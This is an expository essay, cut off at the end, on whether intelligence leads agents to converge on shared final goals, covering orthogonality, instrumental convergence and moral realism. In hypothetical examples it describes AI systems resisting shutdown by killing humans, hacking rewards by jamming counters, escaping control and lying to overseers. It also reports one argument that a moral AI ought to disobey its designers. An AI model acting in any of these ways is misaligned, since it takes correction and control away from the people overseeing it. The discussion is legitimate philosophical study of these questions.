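# Does high intelligence make agents converge on the same final goals? The arguments and the evidence from human differences

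## What it means for intelligent agents to converge on final goals

Goal convergence is the idea that all sufficiently intelligent agents will end up wanting the same few things for their own sake. On the opposing view, intelligence and ultimate aims are largely independent, so a brilliant mind could as easily devote itself to counting sand as to ending poverty. Philosophers debated related questions long before computers existed. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that beliefs cannot motivate anyone to act without some desire. Alan Gewirth argued in 1978 that every agent, simply because it is an agent, must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. Most of the present vocabulary comes from theorists of artificial intelligence (AI), who wanted to know whether a very capable machine would behave morally even if no one designed it to.

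### Goals and intelligence

A goal steers an agent's behaviour towards some outcomes and away from others. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) uses the example of running the Boston marathon. A runner with that goal draws up a training plan, eats well, turns up to practice and stands at the starting line. The training plan is an instrumental goal because she wants it to help her achieve something else. The marathon itself is a final goal if she wants to run it for its own sake, and would still want to if nothing further came of it. But if she runs to raise money for a hospital, and would happily stay at home in return for a cheque of the same size, then the marathon is instrumental too.

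Up to the starting line, her behaviour may look the same in both cases, which makes goals hard to study from the outside. Asking people doesn't fully solve this problem. Jessica Taylor points out in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that a person can switch between calling selfishness and calling altruism their ultimate aim while behaving in much the same way.

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of situation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, equates it with skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily call wisdom or reasonableness. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to a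 mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but notes that the man could still be a superb planner, and so highly intelligent. Defining intelligence to exclude such agents would settle the argument in favor of convergence by word choice alone, and would not make them any less capable.

Some philosophers think the narrow definition unfairly favours the opposite conclusion. Müller and Cannon object that "superintelligence" usually means an intellect far beyond the human one in virtually all domains, including ethical reasoning. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. On his account, a superintelligent agent can certainly think about ethics, but whether it would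 then care about ethics is a separate question that the definition of intelligence should not settle.

### Orthogonality and its rivals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. Such an agent might want only to calculate decimals of pi, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

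Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes two kinds of goal. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. The second kind is too complex to pursue. An agent that needed five planets' worth of material to write down its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal is, could not function as an intelligent being. Armstrong then defends a restricted thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals." This still includes impossible goals, because an agent can try to refute a basic law of logic even though it will fail.

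The restricted thesis is about which agents could exist, not how they might come about. Armstrong claims only that, for each goal the thesis covers, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. He does not claim that someone could raise an agent's intelligence step by step without changing its goal.

Armstrong also names two ways of denying orthogonality, both about superintelligent machines that humans might one day design. Incompleteness is the claim that no such machine could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence is the claim that all such machines would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the weaker claim and can be true without Convergence. For instance, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has given some credence to the idea that powerful AI systems could stably hold only certain goals, perhaps only goals about their own sensory inputs. That would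 rule out a vast range of goals but still allow great variety. Armstrong considers Convergence very unlikely, mainly because designers and self-improving agents would try to prevent it.

The definition of Convergence depends on the word "small", which Armstrong takes to mean smaller than the present range of human motivations. His examples of that range are religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. Superintelligent agents who differed from one another as much as humans do now would therefore not have converged, but they could still often disagree and count as having converged if, for example, they all fell somewhere between the firefighter and the saint.

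The general convergence thesis covers any agent of high enough intelligence, not only machines. "High enough" matters because there may be a convergence threshold, a level of intelligence that agents must exceed before their final goals begin to coincide.

### Possible, easy to build, uncorrelated

Writers on orthogonality often conflate three claims: that a given pairing of intelligence and goal is possible, that it is easy to bring about, and that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, so that knowing how intelligent an agent is would give no clue to what it wants. The first two can be true even if the third is false. For example, a lung surgeon can smoke forty cigarettes a day and can buy them as easily as anyone else, but surgeons who smoke that much are presumably rare.

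Bostrom's thesis is a claim about possibility, and he adds in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. The word "orthogonal" can suggest a stronger claim, because in statistics it commonly describes uncorrelated variables. Some later phrasings are also unclear. Armstrong's fallback thesis is that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on final goals, which could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that intelligence predicts almost nothing about goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes orthogonality as the absence of any "intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals. It then explains this as meaning that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular goal, which is compatible with a strong tendency toward some goals.

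One brilliant person with a cruel final goal is enough to prove that the two can occur together at that level of intelligence, however many other brilliant people are kind. Where no actual case exists, as with superintelligence, people argue from possible designs. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. Humans could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. An agent that wanted paperclips without any payment would face the same planning problem, so some possible agent should be able to solve it equally well. It would be hard to refute the possibility claim, because that requires finding something in the nature of intelligence that excludes the goal.

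The same entry distinguishes this weak form of the thesis from a strong form, on which an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty or complication beyond that of the goal itself. If the strong form is true, the paperclip agent would not need a blind spot to keep it from noticing that its life is pointless. The strong form is about how complicated the agent has to be, and whether anyone knows how to build one is a separate question. The evidence on that question is which goals people have managed to instil, by what methods, and how often the agent ended up with a different goal. Nobody in this debate has to think that all goals are equally easy to instil, and Bostrom himself thinks a paperclip maximiser would be easier to create than an AI with human-like values.

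Evolution may also favour certain pairings of intelligence and goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival. It also argues that stories about paperclip maximisers are highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence is completely separate from values. If the biology is right, there is reason to expect some combinations of mind and goal to be rare among evolved creatures, but not to conclude that those combinations are impossible. Extending the argument to minds that did not evolve needs a separate justification.

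Finding out whether intelligence and goals correlate requires measuring both across many agents, so a thought experiment about a single paperclip maximiser cannot settle it. The answer may also depend on the population. Intelligence and goals could be unrelated across all possible minds, related among humans because humans have similar brains and schooling, and related in some other way among AI systems that a few companies trained on similar text.

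Orthogonality in Bostrom's sense and a statistical kind of convergence could both be true. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, takes roughly this position. Its author accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but denies that realistic training, competition and self-modification would tend to produce one. Armstrong's Convergence covers "all" agents, which makes it a much stronger claim than one covering "nearly all", so an argument that refutes it may not refute the weaker claim.

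### End points, narrowing and average shifts

Häggström, crediting a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes a space in which every point is a possible final goal. An agent whose goals change over time traces a path through this space. If orthogonality holds, most points are possible end points for such paths. If there is an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers and obeys, there is only one end point. Häggström also considers an intermediate case, with a moderate number of end points, each with its own basin of attraction (the region of starting goals from which paths lead to it), and the possibility that paths never settle.

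Agents could converge on final goals that have nothing to do with morality. Taylor formulates, but rejects, a "Diagonality Thesis" that final goals tend towards a single point as intelligence rises, and this thesis does not mention morality. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that any ultimate attractor will be the pursuit of more intelligence, which does not imply kindness to humans. Conversely, agents following a single true morality could end up with different final goals if, as Häggström notes, that morality left some choices to arbitrary tie-breaking rules. Agents may also change their goals because of a threat or a bargain, but the convergence thesis concerns only changes that come from greater intelligence.

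Researchers can compare groups that differ in intelligence, though they cannot observe which goals an agent would eventually reach. These comparisons can produce two different findings that are easy to confuse. Narrowing means that the spread of goals within a group shrinks as intelligence rises. An average shift means that the group's typical goal changes, whatever happens to the spread. Suppose five people of middling intelligence rate how much they value the welfare of strangers for its own sake, from 0 to 10. The top row below shows their scores, and the other rows show invented results for five highly intelligent people.

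| Result | Scores | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling group | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Average shift only | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Narrowing only | 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Shift and narrowing | 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Two camps | 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | 10 |

A study that correlated intelligence with these scores would find a positive relation for "average shift only", where the intelligent disagree exactly as much as everyone else, and no relation for "narrowing only", where they disagree much less. Most studies report averages or correlations, which cannot show convergence on their own. In the shift-only row, the top scorer is already at 10, the highest possible score, so any further rise in the average must bring the group's scores closer together. Some of that narrowing might come from the questionnaire's upper limit rather than from closer agreement.

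In the two-camps row, the spread has grown even though five different positions have become two, which is a small set of goals. A fall in spread is therefore a reasonable test for convergence on a single end point but a poor one for convergence on several, which has to be tested by looking for clusters. Agreement on one question is also weak evidence that people want the same things overall. Five people who all score 8 on the welfare of strangers may differ completely over God, beauty and their own children.

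### Why shared instrumental goals are not enough

Bostrom pairs orthogonality with a second thesis, instrumental convergence. He argues that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals (goal preservation), improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to cure malaria and an agent that wants to fill warehouses with paperclips could both use money, steel and computers.

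Agents that agree about means may share no final goals, and their agreement can make them rivals for the same resources, such as steel. It also lasts only as long as the means are useful. Armstrong notes that an AI that was accumulating power would stop if it found a better way to achieve its goals. Bostrom describes a machine that wants only to calculate decimals of pi. It might promote human welfare while this helped the calculation, but would destroy humans once it expected to get more decimals by doing so. Similar conduct, even good conduct over a long period, is therefore weak evidence of similar final goals. Likewise, if very intelligent people tend to seek education and a secure income, that may show only that both are useful for nearly any goal.

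Agents may agree less than they seem to, even about means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. If two agents have the same use for something but different final goals, they may differ in what they refuse to do to get it.

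Shared means could lead to shared final goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that under selection means become ends, as when a drive to explore the next valley, once useful for survival, grows into a wish to map the cosmic microwave background. If every agent needs intelligence and resources, and whatever an agent needs for long enough becomes something it wants for its own sake, then final goals would gradually converge. Armstrong uses the same mechanism to argue the opposite. He observes that people's instrumental goals, such as filling in papers, walking dogs and assembling cars, seem far more varied than their final ones, so an agent that came to love its means could end up with almost any goal. Which argument is right depends on whether the means that become ends are the few that nearly every agent needs or the many that belong to one job or situation.

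## The argument that intelligence leads to moral truth and so to shared goals

Socrates thought that nobody does wrong knowingly. On his view wickedness is a kind of ignorance, so an agent that understood enough would be good. Two such agents would also want the same things, however different they were to begin with, because they would have discovered the same morality. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

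1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
2. More intelligent agents have more true beliefs.
3. Those true beliefs include moral ones.
4. An agent that believes an act is wrong has some motive not to do it.
5. That motive is strong enough to override or replace the goals the agent had before.

Anyone who grants all five should expect sufficiently intelligent agents to share whatever final goals morality requires. How much they would agree depends on what those requirements are. If morality consists mostly of prohibitions, such as those against killing and lying, two agents could obey it perfectly while one calculates decimals of pi and the other breeds orchids. If it requires everyone to produce as much happiness as possible, agents who obey it could pursue little else.

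*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, gives a more cautious version of the argument. It argues that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including moral ones, that moral beliefs constrain final goals, and that superintelligent agents are therefore very likely to be moral. The post disputes Armstrong's claim that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on final goals. It does not deny that a paperclip maximiser could exist, but it rejects the strong form of orthogonality, which holds that creating such an agent would involve no extra difficulty.

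One commenter replied that each step describes a tendency of unknown strength, so "very likely" does not follow. Rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose that intelligence affects goals only by changing moral beliefs, which change moral motives, which change goals, and that each of these three links is a correlation of 0.7, which is strong by the standards of psychology. In a simple linear model, the correlation between intelligence and moral goals is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The typical goal would become more moral as intelligence rose. But among agents of any one level of intelligence, goals would still vary about 94% as much as in the whole population, and this spread would be no smaller at the top than at the bottom. The spread would narrow only if the links grew stronger as intelligence rose.

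### Could intelligence find moral truths?

Moral realism is a respectable but contested starting point. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024), 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. The argument also needs morality to be the same for everyone. Another commenter on the LessWrong post believes that moral truths exist but differ between species, so that humans would have a different morality if they were more like lions or naked mole rats. Such truths would lead intelligent agents of different species to different goals.

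Even if there is one true morality, getting better at prediction would not obviously lead an agent to correct its false moral beliefs. An agent that is good at prediction and planning will learn about steel, because wrong beliefs about steel lead to collapsed bridges. It will learn what humans think about right and wrong for much the same reason. A machine planning a murder, for example, would benefit from knowing that jurors disapprove of murder. But it could predict their verdict perfectly without settling whether they are right. It is hard to describe an experiment that would come out differently if the moral truth were different and everyone's opinions stayed the same.

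Defenders of the argument often appeal to mathematics. No one can see or touch a prime number, yet people have proved that there are infinitely many. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. Evolution gave humans a general ability to reason, which they then applied to subjects that had nothing to do with survival. On this view, it would be odd if an agent could master every such subject except morality.

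But the comparison is weaker than it looks. Believing in a largest prime leads to a contradiction within a few lines of proof, whereas Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays does not contradict himself. He knows how much the pain will hurt, that he will feel it, and that the names of the days are a convention. If several moralities are each consistent, an agent whose reasoning only removes inconsistencies will end up with whichever one was nearest to its starting point. To do better, the agent needs good starting points or an ability to see directly that certain things matter, and neither is obviously part of being good at achieving goals.

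Humans are the cleverest animals and the only ones with moral theories, which may seem to be evidence that intelligence finds moral truths, but evolutionary debunking arguments challenge this evidence. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain these arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In the example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. Debunkers think natural selection worked like the pill, because it favoured people who cooperated and cared for their children, and would have favoured them whatever the moral truth was.

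The damage depends on how many beliefs the argument undermines. Joyce and Sharon Street direct it at moral beliefs in general. If they are right, humans may have no trustworthy moral beliefs with which to correct the others, and a machine that learned its morality from human writing would start with the same faulty beliefs. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer apply the argument more narrowly, claiming that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not the case for impartial benevolence. On their account, intelligence could do a good deal to bring agents' values closer together, because clever agents would notice which of their values had a suspicious origin and give them up.

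Street thinks moral facts are those that a suitable procedure would construct from the attitudes moral agents actually have. She rejects moral facts that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. On her view, creatures with a different evolutionary history would have different moral facts to discover, and more intelligence would not lead them to agree with us.

Debunking arguments are very controversial, partly because critics suspect that they would discredit far too many other beliefs. But Dale and Saad point out that an AI might change its values in response to such an argument even if the argument is unsound. A more intelligent agent, able to follow the argument, could therefore end up with fewer moral convictions than a less intelligent one.

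### Knowing what is wrong and not caring

For the argument to work, an agent that finds the moral truth must also care about it. Häggström illustrates the difficulty by supposing that objective morality consists of the Ten Commandments. A superintelligent machine that wanted only to win at Go could easily work out that killing everyone would break the commandments, but it would probably still care only about Go.

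Motivational internalists think this misses what is special about moral judgement. On the strong version that Dung examines, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a motive to do it. Externalists think the motive comes from somewhere else, such as sympathy or a wish to be a decent person, and that someone who lacked these could make the judgement without being motivated to act on it. In the 2020 survey, 41% of metaethicists favoured internalism and 45% externalism. The argument for convergence usually relies on both realism and internalism. If opinions on the two were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both. The real share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than other philosophers to be externalists.

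The amoralist is the hard case for internalists. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on why torture is wrong and gives her students sound advice, but would torture a stranger for fifty pounds. An externalist can simply say that she knows torture is wrong and does not care. A strong internalist has to deny that she really judges it wrong, and might say that she uses the word in an inverted-commas sense, meaning only what other people call wrong, or that she has never properly grasped the concept.

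Dung observes that the internalist does not deny that such a professor could exist. The dispute is over whether to call what she says a moral judgement. He applies the same point to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism does not rule this out and implies only that the machine's moral judgements are not genuine, which, he remarks, "is not comforting".

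So internalism does not show that intelligence produces moral motives. If externalism is true, an agent can have the moral belief and lack the motive. If strong internalism is true, a genuine moral belief requires a motive, and the abilities that make a good ethicist do not supply one, so an agent can have all of those abilities and still lack the belief. A defender of convergence could argue that truly grasping why torture is wrong is an intellectual achievement that brings the motive with it, much as tasting good food makes people want more. That may be true of humans, but it is a claim about what causes what in a mind, and it needs evidence about minds. Internalism cannot provide that evidence, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement.

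Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine need not be psychologically normal, and whether it would be practically rational depends on how broadly "rational" is defined. Kant thought that a more rational being would understand morality better and be more strongly moved by it, so a Kantian could say that the amoral professor is less than fully rational. This supports the argument for convergence only if rationality in Kant's demanding sense comes with the ability to achieve goals. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) adds that Kantian convergence, if it happens at all, covers only rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A short-sighted machine might be extremely good at achieving its goals without being an agent of that kind.

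### When the moral motive has to compete

Many people who think eating meat is wrong still eat it. The LessWrong post accepts that other motives could outweigh a moral one, and that an argument from this modest kind of motive does not guarantee that even a perfectly rational, intelligent agent would be moral. The post also mentions a stronger view, on which judging something wrong gives an ideally rational agent a decisive reason not to make it a final goal. But an agent that is not ideally rational can ignore a decisive reason, so the argument again depends on what intelligence includes.

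Bostrom argues that orthogonality does not depend on Hume's theory that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire. The theory would support orthogonality, because moral knowledge alone would not change an agent's goals. But even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent of any intelligence could still pursue any course of action if it had standing desires strong enough to override the moral motive.

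For instance, suppose a machine values each paperclip at one unit and, having learned that killing is wrong, counts each death as a loss of a million units. It will spare anyone whose death would bring it fewer than a million paperclips. A weak machine might never be able to gain more than that by killing someone, but one that could turn whole cities into factories might often be able to. The same moral motive would therefore restrain a machine less as its abilities grew.

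Someone who believes in convergence will reply that an agent that understood morality would also see that paperclips are worthless, and would stop wanting them. People do sometimes lose a desire after thinking about it, and many have overcome disgust by reasoning. But this reply requires moral belief to remove old desires as well as create a new one, and internalism, even in its strong form, implies only that it creates the new one.

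Bostrom gives two other ways that orthogonality could hold even if Hume is wrong. An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that are supposed to motivate it. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires, so a theory of how beliefs give rise to desires would not apply to it. Bostrom also argues that even if there are objective moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to fully comprehend those facts.

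These replies all defend a claim about which agents are possible. Someone could accept everything Bostrom says here and still expect most intelligent agents to be moral, if they thought that most such agents acquire moral knowledge and that this knowledge usually outweighs their other desires.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Bostrom can treat moral comprehension as a separate faculty because he defines intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that this definition does not fit the rest of the case that AI might destroy humanity. They reconstruct that case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They say people find the first premise plausible because they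 imagine general intelligence like ours, but much greater. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goals one has been given. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense, but they argue that the two cannot be combined because "intelligence" means something different in each.

Müller and Cannon also doubt that one meaning of "intelligence" could serve for both premises. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a much more capable version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In the usual stories, such a machine realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To have these thoughts, it must consider the world beyond the Go board. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not then also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find the line between the two kinds of thought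 arbitrary. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep asking which battles are worth fighting. They argue that a machine that could escape human control would have to think like the general.

Häggström, who sees all intelligence as instrumental, replies that being able to consider a statement is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether killing all humans is bad. Whether it concludes that it is bad depends on whether that is true, since intelligence makes agents less likely to accept falsehoods. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement is false and the machine will reject it. If "bad" has an objective meaning independent of the machine's goals, the statement may be true.

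Häggström suspects that Müller and Cannon have assumed moral realism without saying so. He calls the combination of claims they would need the "Moral Realism Tall Order": an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that learns it will act on it. He doubts this combination holds, but admits that if it does, most of his own reasoning fails. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not notice that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal all along would have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. He now concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which a believer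 in the Tall Order would deny.

Even if Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, agents with that ability need not converge on the same goals. Two opposing generals can both be superb at deciding which battles matter while wanting opposite results. Convergence would require reflection to lead everyone to the same goals, and Müller and Cannon do not argue that it would.

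Convergence on moral truth would not necessarily be good for humans either. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. If so, a superintelligent agent would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. *Against Coercion* holds that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would be morally obliged to disobey its designers when their demands conflicted with those values.

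Dung thinks that Müller and Cannon have misunderstood the orthogonality thesis. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could be the best ethicist in the world and fully able to reconsider its goals. If it wanted only paperclips, however, it would have no motive to change its goals to fit its moral conclusions, because the change would probably mean fewer paperclips.

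Humans seem to revise their final goals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would too. Dung offers two replies. The first is that the real final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises, so humans and machines would both keep their final goals. This reply is awkward in a debate about convergence because all humans share those drives. Saints and serial killers would then have the same final goals, and nearly everything people disagree about would be instrumental. It is more natural to count whatever someone wants for its own sake as a final goal, and people do appear to change those goals. Dung's second reply is more promising. He argues that the process that fixes an AI system's final goals may be independent of its reasoning, even if nothing similar is true of humans.

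The philosopher Peter Railton gives a reason to doubt this independence. He suggests, as Dung discusses, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features depend on each other, and he supports this partly with research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, sensitivity to ethics could be a deep feature of highly intelligent systems, and removing it might seriously damage their other abilities. Railton does not claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, so his suggestion is compatible with orthogonality as Bostrom states it, but it would make such an agent unlikely to arise by default.

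Dung again answers that understanding morality does not entail caring about it. Whether this works against Railton depends on what he means by responding to an ethically relevant feature. A psychopath who notices that someone is frightened and uses the fear to control them has responded in one sense. If Railton means only this sort of detection, Dung is right. If he means being moved to help, he is proposing that an agent needs certain final goals to acquire certain abilities, which is what Dung says a critic of orthogonality would have to show. The evidence from psychopaths only weakly supports this proposal, because humans have one evolved brain that handles both sympathy and planning, and an injury or a developmental disorder may affect both even if neither is necessary for the other.

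Dung finds some evidence for independence in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding some behaviour more than other behaviour. Engineers can choose almost any reward and train a system to become excellent at getting it. Systems that play video games often discover an exploit that earns points without playing the game as intended, such as moving endlessly in circles, and they pursue this pointless objective with great skill.

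This evidence has limits, several of which Dung acknowledges. Training fails if rewards come too rarely. It is unclear what would count as the final goal of a system trained in some other way, and even a system that earns high rewards may have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training. Most importantly, a video game is a narrow test. Nobody knows whether engineers could train systems to be competent at a wide range of complicated real-world tasks using a similarly wide range of rewards. If only some rewards worked, highly capable systems would have less varied goals than orthogonality suggests, though those goals might have nothing to do with morality.

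### Why people expect intelligent machines to be moral

Most people do not naturally draw Dung's distinction between moral ability and moral motive. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies in which 3,895 mostly British participants read descriptions of imaginary agents and rated what they expected them to be like. In one study, the agent was either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, whose intelligence experts had supposedly found to be extremely high or very low. Participants expected the highly intelligent agents to be more moral. The described level of intelligence explained about 11% of the variation in these ratings, after allowing for the study's other factors.

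People might have meant only that a clever agent would understand morality better. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining judgements) and moral motivation (concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair). They told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which is close to Bostrom's definition. In the final study, participants read about a breakthrough that took an agent from very low intelligence to superintelligence, then said how much they expected its other traits to change. The table gives the average expected increase, in standard deviations of participants' answers.

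| Expected increase in | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Participants expected competence to rise more than motivation, so they distinguished between the two. But they also expected a large rise in motivation, although the story mentioned only intelligence. They expected the more intelligent AI to be more trustworthy and more dangerous, but in some of the other studies greater intelligence made no difference to perceived danger or slightly reduced it.

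These results help to explain why a brilliant machine devoted to paperclips strikes many people as absurd. But they concern what people expect of machines, not what machines would do, so they do not show that such a machine is possible or that the argument from moral truth fails. Myers and Everett say that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks of it. The studies do weaken any argument that relies on the machine seeming absurd. If people infer good motives from a bare description of competence, they would probably find the paperclip machine absurd whether or not it could exist, so their reaction is poor evidence either way.

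The inference from intelligence to morality may not be merely a bias. The simplest explanation would be a halo effect, in which one good trait makes every other trait look better. Myers and Everett doubt that this fully explains the inference, partly because making an agent more moral raised its perceived intelligence more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality. Some participants may have reasoned, roughly as Socrates did, that an agent able to understand what suffering is like would not want to cause it, though ratings on a scale cannot show how many did.

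## Whether an agent keeps its goals as it becomes more intelligent

A method for building a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might settle whether one is possible, whereas people's expectations cannot. Armstrong offers several methods, most of them wildly impractical, to show that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. Whether an agent would keep its original goal after becoming much more intelligent is a separate question. The answer depends on what the agent learns, what it does to itself and whom it has to compete with.

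### Recipes for an agent with any goal

Armstrong starts with AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and weights each one by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A 100-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one, so AIXI favours simpler explanations. It then calculates how much reward each possible plan would bring if each program were true, averages the results using the weights, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest average.

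AIXI would do the same calculation whatever its rewards were for, whether they came from a device that counted paperclips or one that counted healthy children. Armstrong describes AIXI as the best possible maximiser of reward. So if any measurable goal can be turned into a reward, the best possible agent can have any measurable goal.

AIXI cannot exist because no computer could carry out its calculation, and the versions that a computer could run would need absurd amounts of computing power. Maximizing a reward also differs from pursuing the goal it is meant to measure. An AIXI that could reach its paperclip counter would get more reward by jamming it at the highest reading than by making paperclips, and the AIXI with the child counter would do the same. Both would then pursue only a high reading, so their goals would vary much less than the argument seemed to imply. Armstrong sets aside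 problems about measuring goals. He also suggests a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. This adviser could aim at paperclips directly, but it is no easier to build.

To get from these impossible agents to one that could exist, Armstrong imagines one of them, a super-agent with unlimited resources and some goal G, designing and training a machine that fits in our world and pursues G as well as possible. The machine may be possible even though its designer is not, just as a chess move that only a perfect player would find is still a legal move.

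This assumes that the designer would succeed, which someone who believes in convergence may deny. Perhaps only agents with a particular goal, H, can be very intelligent in the real world. In that case, the super-agent might do best to build an agent that wants H and pay it to work for G.

Armstrong replies by spelling out what the denial involves. Someone who thinks that no efficient real-world agent could have goal G must also believe that:

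- a being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one;
- a human society that badly wanted to design one, and had a million years and vast resources, would fail too;
- a rich human society that was determined to achieve G could not do so, even with the whole society counted as the agent;
- every possible alien society would fail in the same ways;
- no pattern of rewards could train such an agent, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

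He finds these claims extraordinarily strong, especially the one about a society achieving G. The society in the second claim would not have to like G. For example, a powerful being might offer the society riches for designing the agent and threaten to destroy it if it failed. The being might also promise that nobody would ever switch the agent on.

But Armstrong says that all five improbable consequences follow from the claim that no such agent can exist, so they are not independent, and anyone with a good argument for that claim should accept them all. The example of the society is also ambiguous, because people who make paperclips under a tyrant's threats want to survive and make paperclips only as a means. Armstrong can say that the society as a whole has the goal, because he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. But by that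 test, an army of unwilling conscripts also has the goal of winning the war. The example does show that people can apply great ability to almost any goal, but a believer in convergence can accept that.

Another recipe uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Armstrong connects it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took various actions, then takes the one that best serves G. Together they act as a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must also deny that oracles are possible. Armstrong finds this strange, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions. Anyone who denies that oracles are possible must believe that only agents with certain goals can make such predictions, and that they would lose this ability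 if their goals changed.

A believer in convergence could reply that anything able to answer such questions would have the goals that all superintelligent agents share, and would refuse or lie when asked to help with G. Armstrong considers a similar case, in which a committee of human-level AIs devoted to G checks everything a superintelligence does. For convergence to hold, the committee would have to fail however careful it was. He admits that it might fail if the superintelligence were fantastically superhuman.

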